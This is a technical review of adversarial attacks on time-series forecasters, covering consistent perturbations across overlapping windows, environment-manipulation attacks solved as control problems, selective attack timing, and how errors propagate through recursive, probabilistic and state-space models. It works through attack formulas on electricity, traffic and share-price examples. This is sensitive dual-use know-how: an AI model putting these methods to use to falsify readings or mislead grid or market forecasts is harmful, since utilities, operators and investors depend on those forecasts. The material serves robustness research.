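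The objection fails when windows overlap, because bounding the norm of changes to a single window cannot ensure that the attacker uses the same false reading in the next one.

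## What changes when one observation appears in many forecasts?

Suppose a utility records five hourly demand readings, 50, 52, 55, 53 and 56 megawatts, and predicts each next hour from the last three readings:

$$\hat v_{t+1} = 1.2\,v_t + 0.3\,v_{t-1} - 0.5\,v_{t-2}.$$

The negative weight on the oldest reading makes the forecast follow the trend, because a low starting point suggests that demand is rising. The utility makes a forecast after each of the third, fourth and fifth readings. An attacker wants all three forecasts to be as high as possible and can change any reading by up to 1 megawatt.

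An attacker who treats each forecast separately lowers the oldest reading in the window and raises the other two. This adds 0.5 + 0.3 + 1.2 = 2 megawatts to the forecast.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 | Rise in forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 50 | 52 | 55 | 53 | 56 | |
| Attack on forecast 1 | 49 | 53 | 56 | | | 2.0 |
| Attack on forecast 2 | | 51 | 56 | 54 | | 2.0 |
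| Attack on forecast 3 | | | 54 | 54 | 57 | 2.0 |
| One value per reading | 49 | 51 | 56 | 54 | 57 | 1.4, 2.0 and 1.0 |

These attacks are incompatible because they require different values for the same reading. Reading 2 has to be 53 for one forecast and 51 for the next. Reading 3 has to be 56 until it becomes the oldest in the window, and then 54. With a single false value per reading, the attacker can raise the forecasts by at most 1.47 megawatts on average, as the last row shows. A test that attacks each window separately would give 2 megawatts, or 36% more.

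### Who could carry out a per-window attack?

An attacker who wants one reading to have different values in different windows has to rewrite the model's input at every forecast, for example with malware on the server that runs the model. Someone who tampers with a meter cannot do this, because the meter sends each reading once and the utility stores it. Every window that includes the reading then contains the same false value.

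Even an attacker on the server risks detection. Two consecutive inputs share all but one of their readings, so a defender who keeps the previous input can check whether the shared readings still match. The check would miss an attacker who alters each reading once, on arrival. It would also raise false alarms for series that change legitimately after publication, such as national income estimates, which statistical agencies revise for years.

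The temporally unified perturbations of Su and colleagues rule out contradictory values. If $\delta_{n,l}$ is the change to position $l$ of window $n$, and $p_t$ is the change at timestamp $t$, the requirement is

$$\delta_{n,l} = p_{n+l-1}.$$

An attacker has far less freedom when each reading must have the same altered value in every window that contains it. Over 1,000 consecutive windows of 96 readings from a single series, the attacker chooses 96,000 numbers in a per-window attack but only 1,095 in a unified attack, which alters each reading once.

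### Finding one change that suits many forecasts

A change to one reading should do as much damage as possible over all the forecasts that use it. Su and colleagues therefore add up the gradients from every window that contains the reading:

$$g_t = \sum_{n:\, v_t \in x_n} \frac{\partial}{\partial v_t}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_n + \delta_n),\, y_n\big).$$

In the five-reading example, raising reading 3 by 1 megawatt changes the three forecasts by 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5 megawatts. These changes sum to 1.0, so the attacker raises the reading even though this lowers the third forecast. For reading 2 the sum is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the attacker lowers that reading.

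With a neural network, the gradient at one reading depends on the changes already made to the others, so the attack proceeds in rounds. In each round, the attacker computes one gradient per window, adds up the gradients for the same timestamp, and moves each reading by 1% of its value in the direction of the sum. A momentum term carries over part of the direction from earlier rounds, which makes the steps steadier. After ten rounds, no reading has changed by more than 10%. The attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary iterative attack, because each round still needs only one gradient per window.

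Su and colleagues tested the attack on four forecasters with different designs (FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer), using a lookback window and horizon of 96 steps each. The data covered electricity transformer measurements (ETT), customers' electricity use and road traffic. The table shows the increase in mean squared error, based on averages over the four models, when the attacker has full access to the model. PGD is projected gradient descent, and MI-FGSM is an iterative attack with momentum.

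| Data | PGD | MI-FGSM | Unified attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 4.6% | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Electricity | 5.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| Traffic | 1.9% | 3.1% | 9.5% |

One model accounts for much of the electricity result: iTransformer's error rose by 55.6%, while the other three rose by 15% to 24%.

The comparison also favours the unified attack. PGD and MI-FGSM produce a different change for every window, and Su and colleagues made them consistent by picking one of the competing changes at random for each timestamp. In the five-reading example, a random pick would raise the three forecasts by a total of 3.5 megawatts on average, compared with 4.4 for the best consistent choice. Averaging the competing changes, or using their most common direction, would probably have given a stronger baseline.

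PGD's random start also weakened it. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and takes ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so a reading that starts at the wrong end of its range can only get back to its true value. If the starting points are uniform, readings reach 75% of the allowed change on average, even when every step goes in the right direction. On ETT and electricity, PGD did about 73% as much damage as the same iterative attack without a random start, so MI-FGSM is the fairer comparison.

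Su and colleagues also drop the consistency requirement for the baselines and attack TimesNet on the traffic data. The one-step gradient attack, which had raised the squared error by 3.8% with random picks, then raised it by 85.9%. The strongest per-window attack raised it by 105.3%, almost seven times the 15.5% from the unified attack. This is the most direct measurement of how much per-window tests can overstate the damage, but it covers one model and one dataset. The true gap may be smaller, because a better search might find consistent changes that do more damage.

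Per-window attacks lost their advantage when the attacker had no access to the target model. Perturbations built on TimesNet raised the error of the other three forecasters by 0.9% on average with the unified attack and by at most 0.2% with any per-window attack. The unified attack may have done better because summing over many windows cancels effects specific to the model used to build the perturbation. All these effects are small, though, and every attack reduced SegRNN's error by at least 2.7%.

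### Acting before the future is known

A consistent attack may still be impossible in real time. The unified attack computes the change at timestamp $t$ from every window that contains that reading. The last of these windows starts at $t$, and its target ends at $t + L + H - 1$. With $L = H = 96$ and hourly data, the attacker would need readings from up to 191 hours (almost eight days) later. A live attacker would have to use forecasts instead, and Su and colleagues do not test how much damage the attack would then do.

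In the five-reading example, the forecaster was linear and the attacker wanted to raise its output, so the best changes depended only on the weights. The attacker could choose them without knowing the future. An attacker who wanted to maximize squared error would also need to know whether each forecast would be too high or too low.

An attacker who acts in time order can plan ahead even without knowing future values. A greedy attacker would set the first three readings to raise the first forecast as much as possible, then raise each new reading as it arrived. The forecasts would rise by 2, 1 and 1 megawatts, for a total of 4. The plan in the last row of the table lowers reading 2, which makes the rise in the first forecast 0.6 megawatts smaller but the rise in the next 1 megawatt larger.

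### Changing the environment

So far, the attacker has falsified readings while actual demand stayed the same. Statisticians call such a corrupted reading an additive outlier. An attacker might instead change demand itself, for example by switching on large machines. Such a shock, which statisticians call an innovation outlier, may also affect later values.

Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, study an attacker who delivers shocks over time. Their victim is an AR(p) model, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last $p$ values. At each step the attacker adds a push $u_t$ to the random noise $w_t$ that already affects the environment:

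$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \dots, x_{t-q+1},\, u_t + w_t).$$

In earlier work by Alfeld and colleagues, the attacker could wait until all the values used in a forecast were known. Here the attacker has to choose each change before seeing the values that follow.

In one example, the environment follows $x_{t+1} = 1 + 0.5x_t + u_t + w_t$ and the forecaster predicts $0.9 + 0.6x_t$. Without an attack, values settle around 2 and the forecast around 2.1. To bring the forecast down to 1, the attacker needs $x_t$ to be about 0.17, which is 1.83 below its usual level. An attacker who falsifies readings would have to subtract 1.83 from every reading. An attacker who pushes the environment itself needs only about 0.92 per step, half as much, because half of the previous shift remains.

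The attacker's total cost has two parts, the squared distance between forecasts and their targets and the effort spent on pushes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \beta_{t'|t}\,\big(y_{t'|t} - y^\dagger_{t'|t}\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} u_t^2 .$$

Here $y_{t'|t}$ is the forecast for time $t'$ made at time $t$, $y^\dagger_{t'|t}$ is the attacker's target, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on perturbations. The weights $\beta_{t'|t}$ set how much each forecast matters to the attacker. An attacker whose contract settles on the last day can put all the weight on forecasts for that day. This cost function does not depend on forecast error. If an attacker pushes demand down and the forecaster correctly predicts lower demand, the attack may succeed even though the forecast is accurate.

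When the environment is linear, the problem is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory with an exact solution. Let $z$ hold a constant 1 and the last $p$ values, let the matrix $A$ advance the environment by one step, and let the vector $B$ add the push to the newest value. If $c_t(z)$ is the cost of the forecasts made in state $z$, the lowest expected cost from time $t$ onward is

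$$V_t(z) = c_t(z) + \min_u \Big\{ \lambda u^2 + \mathbb{E}\, V_{t+1}\big(Az + B(u + w_t)\big) \Big\}, \qquad V_T(z) = 0 .$$

The calculation starts at the end, where nothing remains to be paid, and works backwards. At each step the cost is a quadratic function, $V_{t+1}(z) = z^\top P_{t+1} z + z^\top q_{t+1} + r_{t+1}$, so setting the derivative to zero gives the best push:

$$u_t = -\,\frac{2B^\top P_{t+1} A z + B^\top q_{t+1}}{2\,(\lambda + B^\top P_{t+1} B)} .$$

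The result is a rule that gives a perturbation for every possible state, rather than a fixed list of perturbations. The attacker can compute this rule in advance and apply it to whatever values occur.

Chen and Zhu compared this attacker with a greedy one who considers only the current change and its effect on the next forecast. In an oscillating environment, where the attacker aimed to halve the forecast's normal swings, the attacker's average loss over 50 trials was 133.9 with no attack, 11.5 with the planned attack and 1,492 with the greedy attack. The greedy attack was therefore much worse for the attacker than doing nothing. The forecaster gave the newest value a weight of 0.41 and the value two steps earlier a weight of −0.68, so cancelling the delayed effect of an earlier change takes a new change about 1.7 times as large, which the attacker must later cancel too.

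Planning helped much less in a model of US economic growth from 1947 to 1991. The model is nonlinear, so the attacker plans with a linear approximation, carries out only the first step of the plan and then plans again. The attacker's average loss was 0.000687 without an attack, 0.000323 with the greedy attack and 0.000303 with planning, which is 6% lower than with the greedy attack.

An attacker that does not know the environment or the forecaster can estimate both. In a further simulation of 50 steps, Chen and Zhu let the attacker watch for the first 17 steps, fit linear models to its observations, and refit them at every later step. The quantity the attacker was trying to minimize averaged 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker that knew both the environment and the forecaster. The simulations used small one-variable systems and linear forecasters, so the results don't indicate how well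 planning would work against a large neural network.

### Saving the budget for the right moment

Penalizing each push discourages large changes but does not limit how many times the attacker can act. An attacker who fears detection might make only a few attempts and try to save them for the most vulnerable moments. Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adversarial Attacks*, analyse this choice for a stream of $n$ separate inputs, of which the attacker may attack $k$. As each input arrives, the attacker sees how much damage an attack on it would do and must decide whether to attack it, with no chance to return to it later.

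The problem matches the secretary problem from probability theory, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one immediately. Mladenovic and colleagues' algorithm processes an initial part of the stream without attacking and keeps a list of the $k$ highest values. It then attacks any input whose value is at least as high as the lowest on the list, updates the list, and stops after $k$ attacks. In a long stream with two attacks allowed, it collects on average at least 42.7% of the value available to an attacker who knows the whole stream in advance. With four attacks, the guarantee rises to 47.7%.

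In experiments on images, the algorithm did much better than its guarantee. The attacker could not query the target model and judged each image by the loss of a similar model. On CIFAR-10, with 100 attempts and a one-step gradient attack, choosing images at random fooled the target 59.2% of the time. The algorithm fooled it 86.3% of the time, nearly as often as an attacker who picked the images on which the target had the highest loss (87.3%). Against models trained to resist attacks, random choice succeeded 32.6% of the time and the algorithm 96.5%. An average over all inputs can therefore make a model look fairly robust even when an attacker who waits for vulnerable inputs would almost always succeed.

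The guarantee does not carry over to forecasting, because it requires the inputs to arrive in random order. Mladenovic and colleagues met this condition by shuffling their test images, but the readings in a time series arrive in a fixed order. If forecasts become more vulnerable as winter demand grows, an attacker who sets a threshold in September will run out of attempts in November, before the January peak. The analysis also treats the value of each attack as separate, but in a series, one altered reading affects up to $L$ forecasts, and its total effect depends on readings that have not yet arrived.

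*INTARG* applies selective timing to electricity forecasting. The target is a neural network that uses recent data to predict household power use one step ahead, along with an interval meant to contain the true value with a chosen probability. At each step, the attacker compares the interval's width with recent widths and, for a 10% attack rate, attacks only if it is at or above their 90th percentile. Each attack uses one of three standard gradient methods.

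*INTARG* reports results on minute-by-minute data from one household and from 25 houses in Texas, scaled to run from 0 to 1. In one result, attacking fewer than 10% of time steps produced an error 2.42 times as large as that from another attack that ignores uncertainty and acts about equally often. The 2.42 figure is therefore not a comparison with the forecaster's normal error.

The selective attack's advantage may come mainly from choosing moments that were already hard to forecast. *INTARG* computes the error only over the attacked steps and does not report the error at those steps without the attack. It also describes wide intervals as a sign of high confidence, when they normally mean that the forecaster is uncertain. If the forecaster already makes large errors at the attacked steps, an attack that changed nothing would still score well on this measure.

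The effect of a larger budget supports this explanation. The table shows the root mean squared error on the single household under an iterative gradient attack.

| Largest change per value | Selective timing | Ignoring uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 |
| 0.10 | 0.289 | 0.203 |
| 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 |

Tripling the budget more than doubled the forecast error under the attack that ignores uncertainty, but raised it by only 11% under selective timing. At the largest budget, the errors under the two attacks differed by only 8%. Selective attacks were harder to detect, however. At the smallest budget in the table, a detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.248 for selective attacks, compared with 0.434 for the attack that ignores uncertainty.

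The attack rule in *INTARG* follows time order but does not ensure that a reading keeps the same value in every forecast that uses it. When the interval is narrow, the attacker leaves the input clean. If the previous minute's input contained altered readings, they would have to return to their true values for the next forecast, which someone tampering with a meter could not make happen.

### Errors that persist across windows

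A single strange output may not matter if a person or a control system waits for several in a row before acting. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) study this situation at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Bent crystals in its Large Hadron Collider steer stray particles into an absorber, but only when the crystals are at almost exactly the right angle. While a crystal rotates, two monitors record radiation, and a neural network classifies a sliding window of the recordings. Operators watch the sequence of predictions to find the correct angle.

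Fink and colleagues study a classifier rather than a forecaster, but its windows overlap in the same way. They define an adversarial sequence as a run of consecutive windows that the network misclassifies, in which each window keeps all the altered values from the previous one and only the newest sample can be newly altered. They call a run of one window spurious if it cannot continue.

To show that a run must end, a defender would have to prove that no allowed change to the newest sample causes another error. This is an ordinary certification problem with far fewer variables, since each sample contains only two values. But the answer depends on the changes already in the window. A run that must end after one set of changes might have continued after another, so an attacker who wants a long run has to plan ahead, as in the control problem.

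Fink and colleagues tested the idea on one recording. They searched for a single perturbation that would lower the network's confidence in the correct angle over windows 190 to 205, limiting the change in each channel to 12% of its standard deviation. Throughout those windows, the prediction changed from the correct angle to a less effective one. The attacker knew the whole recording in advance, and the evidence is a plot of this one case, so the experiment shows that a single perturbation can cause a run of wrong predictions, but not how common such runs are.

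Test accuracy alone doesn't show whether errors are scattered or consecutive. If a network misclassified 10% of windows independently, the chance of getting five given consecutive windows all wrong would be 1 in 100,000. But when windows overlap, a false reading that stays in the data appears in several of them, so a single attack could routinely cause five errors in a row.

The CERN study also found that tests can exaggerate the threat even within one window. Its network first normalizes each window by that window's mean and standard deviation, as forecasting models commonly do too. In the five-reading example, the true value of 55 becomes 1.30 in the first window and 0.27 in the third. A consistent change in megawatts looks different in each normalized window, so the attack has to enforce consistency on the raw readings.

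Standard attack software often perturbs the normalized values directly. Fink and colleagues show that even a tiny change to one normalized value can produce an input that no raw recording could generate, because its mean is no longer zero or its standard deviation is no longer one. When they attacked the normalized inputs without correction, only 9.5% of test windows appeared to withstand the attack. The figure was 76.7% after they converted the results back to raw recordings and checked them against the real system and its noise limits.

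### When per-window tests overstate the threat, and when they understate it

For average damage, the per-window attacker is always at least as strong as someone who alters each reading once, provided that both face the same limit on each reading. An attacker who may choose a separate change for every window can also choose the same one each time. Acting in real time restricts the attacker further. If $D$ is the largest average loss an attacker can cause,

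$$D_{\text{real time}} \le D_{\text{unified}} \le D_{\text{per window}} .$$

A proof that limits average damage in the per-window setting therefore also covers an attacker who tampers with a sensor. Surviving a per-window gradient attack does not provide the same guarantee. A forecaster that fails a per-window test may still be safe against the sensor attacker, as the large gap on the traffic data suggests.

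Per-window tests understate the threat when the budget limits the number of altered readings. Suppose a test allows one altered reading in each 96-hour window. An attacker who changes one reading every 96 hours stays within that limit and affects every forecast. Over a year, this takes about 91 false readings, while a test that counted a separate alteration for each window would count more than 8,600.

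Averages can also hide damage when the attacker cares about one critical forecast. If an attack could move a forecast by 5 megawatts in 99% of hours and by 50 in the remaining 1%, the average would be 5.45 megawatts. An attacker who can wait for a vulnerable hour can move that hour's forecast by 50 megawatts, and if the hour coincides with a shortage of generating capacity, the average is a poor measure of the harm.

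A limit on changes to readings does not cover an attacker who changes the environment being measured. A false reading drops out of a model's 96-hour input window after 96 hours, but the effect of a real change in demand can last longer. If each hour's demand keeps 99% of the previous hour's deviation from normal, 38% of the initial deviation remains when the first affected reading drops out of the window. All of the readings are accurate, so comparing them with a second meter's readings would reveal nothing wrong.

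## How does a changed input spread through a recursive forecast?

A false reading leaves the lookback window after $L$ steps. In a recursive forecast, its effect can last longer because the window by then holds predictions that the model made from the false reading. Whether the effect fades or grows depends on the model. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) gives an example small enough to follow by hand.

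### Two readings, three forecasts

The forecaster uses an AR(2) model, with a weight of 0.5 on the newest value and −0.6 on the one before it:

$$\hat v_{t+1} = 0.5\,v_t - 0.6\,v_{t-1}.$$

Monday's reading is 1 and Tuesday's is 2. The model forecasts Wednesday from these two readings, then uses its own forecasts as inputs for later days. The last column shows what happens when an attacker adds 0.1 to Tuesday's reading.

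| Day | Calculation | Forecast | Change caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 | 0.40 | +0.0500 |
| Thursday | 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 | −1.00 | −0.0350 |
| Friday | 0.5 × (−1) − 0.6 × 0.4 | −0.74 | −0.0475 |

The attack lowers Thursday's forecast by 0.06 through Tuesday's reading, which has a weight of −0.6, and raises it by 0.025 through the higher Wednesday forecast. Friday's forecast moves more than Thursday's, even though its calculation uses no readings.

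Matrix notation makes it easy to follow the change over any number of steps. Let $s_t$ hold the last two values. One forecasting step multiplies $s_t$ by a fixed matrix $A$, so $h$ steps multiply it by $A^h$:

$$s_t = \begin{pmatrix} v_t \\ v_{t-1} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.6 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat s_{t+h} = A^h s_t .$$

If the attacker changes the starting values by $\delta$, the result after $h$ steps changes by $A^h \delta$, whatever the readings were. In a neural network, the effect also depends on the readings. For small changes, it is approximately $J_{h-1} \cdots J_1 J_0 \delta$, where $J_k$ is the Jacobian (the matrix of the model's partial derivatives) at step $k$ of the forecast.

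### Decay, persistence and temporary growth

The eigenvalues of $A$ determine how a change evolves in the long run. In the example they are a complex pair with absolute value $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$, so a change swings between positive and negative while shrinking by about 23% per step on average. After 24 steps, the extra 0.1 on Tuesday shifts the forecast by less than 0.0001.

When the largest eigenvalue is one, which statisticians call a unit root, the change never fades. If a model forecasts tomorrow's value as today's value, a change of 0.1 in today's value shifts every later forecast by 0.1. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, and a change of 0.1 in the latest reading grows to 0.15, then 0.175, and approaches 0.2. With an eigenvalue above one, the change can grow without limit.

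Even a stable model can amplify a change for a while. Weights of 1.7 and −0.72 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.8, so every change eventually dies out. But a change of 0.1 in the latest reading shifts the forecast $h$ steps ahead by

$$0.1 \times 10\,\big(0.9^{\,h+1} - 0.8^{\,h+1}\big).$$

The two terms nearly cancel at first, but $0.8^{h+1}$ shrinks faster, so the cancellation weakens. The shift peaks at 0.27 after five steps and stays above 0.1 through the 20th. An attacker targeting the forecast five steps ahead gets almost three times the original change, even though the model would pass a stability test.

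*Associating the Invariant Subspaces of a Non-Normal Matrix with Transient Effects* (2019) studies this kind of growth, which a matrix's eigenvalues do not predict. It occurs only when the matrix is non-normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are not at right angles to one another. The largest singular value of $A$ gives the greatest possible growth in one step. However, *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) points out that growth from a particular starting direction can peak several steps later. Finding the worst change for a horizon of $h$ steps therefore requires examining $A^h$ itself.

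### Why a one-step bound is not enough

Suppose a proof shows that when no input changes by more than $\epsilon$, the next forecast changes by at most $1.1\epsilon$. Applying that bound 24 times allows the 24th forecast to change by up to $1.1^{24}\epsilon \approx 9.8\epsilon$.

The AR(2) model of Alfeld and colleagues has this one-step sensitivity, because $0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$. Compounding it over 24 steps gives a bound of about $9.8\epsilon$, but changing both starting readings by up to $\epsilon$ can move the 24th forecast by at most $0.0026\epsilon$. The compounded bound is almost 4,000 times too large for this model, though it is correct for the model $\hat v_{t+1} = 1.1\,v_t$. Both models have the same one-step sensitivity, so we cannot tell from it which of them amplifies an attack.

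Keeping a separate limit for each value in the window helps only a little, lowering the 24-step factor for the AR(2) model from 9.8 to 4.5. The calculation still assumes every shift could take its worst sign at every step, but the shifts come from the same two false readings, and their effects largely cancel.

Engineers face the same difficulty when a neural network controls a machine and its output affects its next input. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) computes the set of states such a system could reach and names the build-up of approximation error over many steps as an open problem. It suggests computing the set for $n$ steps at once. For a linear forecaster this only requires computing $A^n$, but for a neural network a verifier would have to analyse $n$ copies of the network in series, which takes much more computation.

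### Would direct forecasting be safer?

Forecasters have long worried about feedback for reasons unrelated to attacks. In the review *Forecasting* (2020), Souhaib Ben Taieb writes that practitioners often prefer the direct strategy because it avoids accumulating forecast errors. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) tests nine deep architectures designed to output all the steps together.

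The accumulated errors include new mistakes that the model makes at every step. If $e_k$ is the error after $k$ steps and $r_k$ is the new mistake, then for small errors

$$e_{k+1} \approx J_k e_k + r_k .$$

An attacker who alters only the readings adds one error at the start, which is then multiplied, to first order, by the same Jacobians. A model can therefore accumulate large forecast errors while damping an attack. It can also amplify an attack despite making accurate one-step forecasts, if its Jacobians are large.

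Removing the loop does not by itself remove the sensitivity. In the AR(2) example, Friday's forecast works out to

$$-0.475 \times \text{Tuesday} + 0.21 \times \text{Monday}.$$

A direct forecaster with these two weights would give the same forecast as the recursive one, so any attack would change both forecasts by the same amount. The two strategies differ in robustness only if they learn different functions in training.

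Green, Day and Abdallah (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, compare how well recursive and direct strategies can approximate the best possible forecast. They find no structural difference with linear predictors, but with nonlinear ones either strategy can do better, depending on the data. They also show that the recursive forecast's estimation variance, the part of its error that comes from learning on limited data, equals the one-step variance times an amplification factor. That factor measures sensitivity to the model's parameters, whereas an evasion attack exploits sensitivity to the model's inputs, so the result does not show which strategy is more robust.

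*To See Far, Look Close* (2026) proposes recursion in blocks, which lies between the two strategies. A 96-step forecast in blocks of 24 takes four passes through the model instead of 96. If each pass multiplied a change in its input by at most 1.1, the change could grow by a factor of at most about 1.5 over four passes, compared with about 9,400 over 96. However, predicting a whole block may well be more sensitive to such changes than predicting one step.

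### Choosing the inputs to reach a target

Alfeld and colleagues use the linear structure to compute the best attack exactly. They call it "poisoning" in their title, but researchers would now call it evasion because the model is already trained.

The attacker wants the forecasts to come close to a chosen sequence $\tau$ without paying too much for the changes $\delta$. Let $\hat v$ be the forecasts without an attack, and let $M$ be the matrix that turns changes in the inputs into changes in the forecasts. With quadratic costs, the attacker solves

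$$\min_\delta \; \tfrac12\,(\hat v + M\delta - \tau)^\top W\,(\hat v + M\delta - \tau) + \lambda\,\delta^\top R\,\delta .$$

The matrix $W$ sets how much each forecast matters, $R$ sets how costly it is to change each reading, and $\lambda$ balances the two goals. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\delta^* = -\,(Q + 2\lambda R)^{-1} c, \qquad Q = M^\top W M, \qquad c = M^\top W(\hat v - \tau).$$

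Suppose the attacker's only goal is to move Friday's forecast from −0.74 to 0. If changes to both readings are penalized equally ($R = I$) and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best attack raises Monday's reading by 0.33 and lowers Tuesday's by 0.75. Friday's forecast rises to −0.32. Wednesday's falls from 0.40 to −0.17, so someone who compares Wednesday's forecast with what happens that day might notice the attack before Friday.

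The formula covers attackers who can make any change but incur a penalty for it. Other attackers face hard limits, such as the hacker Alfeld and colleagues describe, who can add a limited number of fake visits to a website each day but cannot remove real ones. Such limits turn the attacker's problem into a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

An attacker cannot produce some target forecasts, however much they change the readings. The model computes each forecast from the two values before it, so if Wednesday's forecast is 1 and Thursday's is 10, Friday's must be $0.5 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 4.4$. The target (1, 10, 10) is therefore impossible, and the closest possible forecast, with all three days weighted equally, is about (−1.1, 11.7, 6.5). In general, an attacker who can change $d$ readings has at most $d$ independent choices, so when a linear model forecasts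 more than $d$ steps, most targets are impossible to produce. Other targets are possible but require very large changes. To get 1 for Wednesday and 10 for Thursday, the attacker would have to replace readings of 1 and 2 with about −14.9 and −15.8.

The same rigid structure lets an attacker recover the model's weights. Alfeld and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees the forecasts 0.4, −1 and −0.74, and knows that Tuesday's reading was 2 and that the model uses two values, can work out both weights. Thursday's and Friday's forecasts give two equations in two unknowns, and solving them gives 0.5 and −0.6. A single published forecast from a direct model would not reveal its weights this way, because each step has its own weights.

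In simulations with AR(5) models and seven-step forecasts, Alfeld and colleagues compared the optimal attack with two simpler ones. A greedy attacker optimized one reading at a time, starting with the latest, and a random attacker tried 100 changes and kept the best. No reading could change by more than a third. The optimal attack's advantage varied a lot among the first four models, and for some it was unclear whether optimizing helped much. Over 1,000 randomly drawn models, however, the optimal attack clearly beat both alternatives.

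They also fitted an AR(5) model to US natural gas prices from 2014 and forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted the forecast to spike on days five and ten, and another wanted dips on the same days. Both could only raise past values, by a total of 0.1 in price units. The first attacker came very close to both spikes. The second achieved the dip on day ten but largely missed the one on day five because of these limits. Larger or downward changes could have produced it.

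### Attacking forecasts built from random paths

Many neural forecasters predict a probability distribution for the next value, draw a random sample from it and feed that sample back in as input. Repeating this thousands of times gives many possible futures, which the forecaster averages. An attacker trying to shift that average needs its gradient with respect to the input readings, but ordinary differentiation does not work through a random draw.

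Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, compared two ways around this. The score-function method uses each simulated path's outcome to weight the gradient of that path's log-probability. It works for almost any distribution but gives noisy estimates. The reparametrization method draws all the random numbers in advance and writes each sampled value as

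$$y_i = \mu_i + \eta_i\,\sigma_i ,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation, and $\eta_i$ is standard normal noise that does not depend on the readings. With the noise fixed, each path is an ordinary differentiable function of the input, and the attacker can differentiate through the whole loop.

Suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus standard normal noise, and the attacker wants to know how the latest reading affects the expected value two steps ahead. Reparametrization gives the exact answer, $0.9^2 = 0.81$, from a single path. If the latest reading is 10, a score-function estimate from one path has a standard deviation of about 7.4. Reducing the sampling error to a tenth of the true value would require averaging more than 8,000 paths, although standard variance-reduction methods would lower that number.

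Dang-Nhu and colleagues tested both methods on forecasts of US share prices from the 1990s. The model took 241 daily prices and predicted the next ten. They measured an attack's size by the relative changes in price, $\big(\sum_i (\delta_i/x_i)^2\big)^{1/2}$, so a budget of 0.016 allows one price to change by 1.6%, or 100 prices by 0.16% each. At a budget of 0.1, attacks meant to flip buy or sell decisions succeeded in 16% more cases with reparametrization than with the score-function method.

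They then attacked a strategy that buys the ten shares with the highest predicted gains and sells the ten with the lowest. Without an attack, it gained about 0.96% over ten days. An attack budget of 0.016 was enough to turn the gain into a loss. This result is a worst case, because the attacker could alter the price history of every share and chose each target using the share's actual return over the next ten days, which someone could profit from without attacking a model.

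In the second test, the model forecast 24 hours of electricity consumption from 168 hourly readings. The attacker aimed to halve the forecast for hour 18. With a budget of 1.0, the attack using reparametrization lowered that forecast by at least 20% in 70% of cases. If the budget is measured as it was for share prices, a budget of 1.0 corresponds to changing every reading by about 7.7%.

In the paper's electricity examples, the altered forecast stays close to the original for the first few hours and then falls well below it. The attacker in the AR(2) example could not do this, because two readings were too few to move Friday's forecast while keeping Wednesday's and Thursday's in place. An attacker with 168 readings to change has much more freedom. An operator who checks the first hours of such a forecast against incoming data would find little wrong.

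### State-space forecasters

A state-space model summarizes the past in a hidden state, which it updates at every step. Anand and Pappas (2026) analyse one such model, Spacetime, in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*. Its encoder processes the lookback window, and its decoder then produces forecasts while predicting its own next inputs.

With one encoder layer, one decoder layer and no nonlinear parts, the forecasts are again a matrix $M$ times the readings. If the attacker's changes have a Euclidean length of at most one, the largest possible movement of the forecasts is exactly

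$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 1} \|M\delta\|_2 = \sigma_{\max}(M),$$

the largest singular value of $M$. The corresponding right singular vector is the best attack. In the AR(2) example with three forecasts, $\sigma_{\max}(M)$ is 0.92, and the attacker reaches it by raising Monday's reading by 0.64 and lowering Tuesday's by 0.77.

For the simplified Spacetime model, the effect of reading $j$ on forecast $i$, counting both from zero, is

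$$M_{ij} = \bar C\,(\bar A + \bar B \bar K)^i \sum_{k=j}^{L-1} \bar A^{\,L-1-k}\,\bar B\, C A^{k-j} B .$$

The encoder matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ carry the change through the lookback window, and $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ carry it into the decoder's state. $\bar K$ then produces the decoder's next input from its current state, and repeating this feedback loop gives the power of $\bar A + \bar B \bar K$. If $A$ or $\bar A$ has an eigenvalue larger than one in absolute value, the effect of old readings can grow exponentially with the window length. If $\bar A + \bar B \bar K$ has such an eigenvalue, the effect can grow exponentially with the horizon.

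Anand and Pappas also bound the exact value using $\|M\|_1$, the largest total effect that any single reading has on all the forecasts:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt H}\,\|M\|_1 \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}(M) \;\le\; \sqrt L\,\|M\|_1 .$$

With their electricity settings of $L = 84$ and $H = 12$, the upper bound is about 32 times the lower one. The inequality helps explain which parts of the model matter, but a user who wants a number should compute $\sigma_{\max}(M)$.

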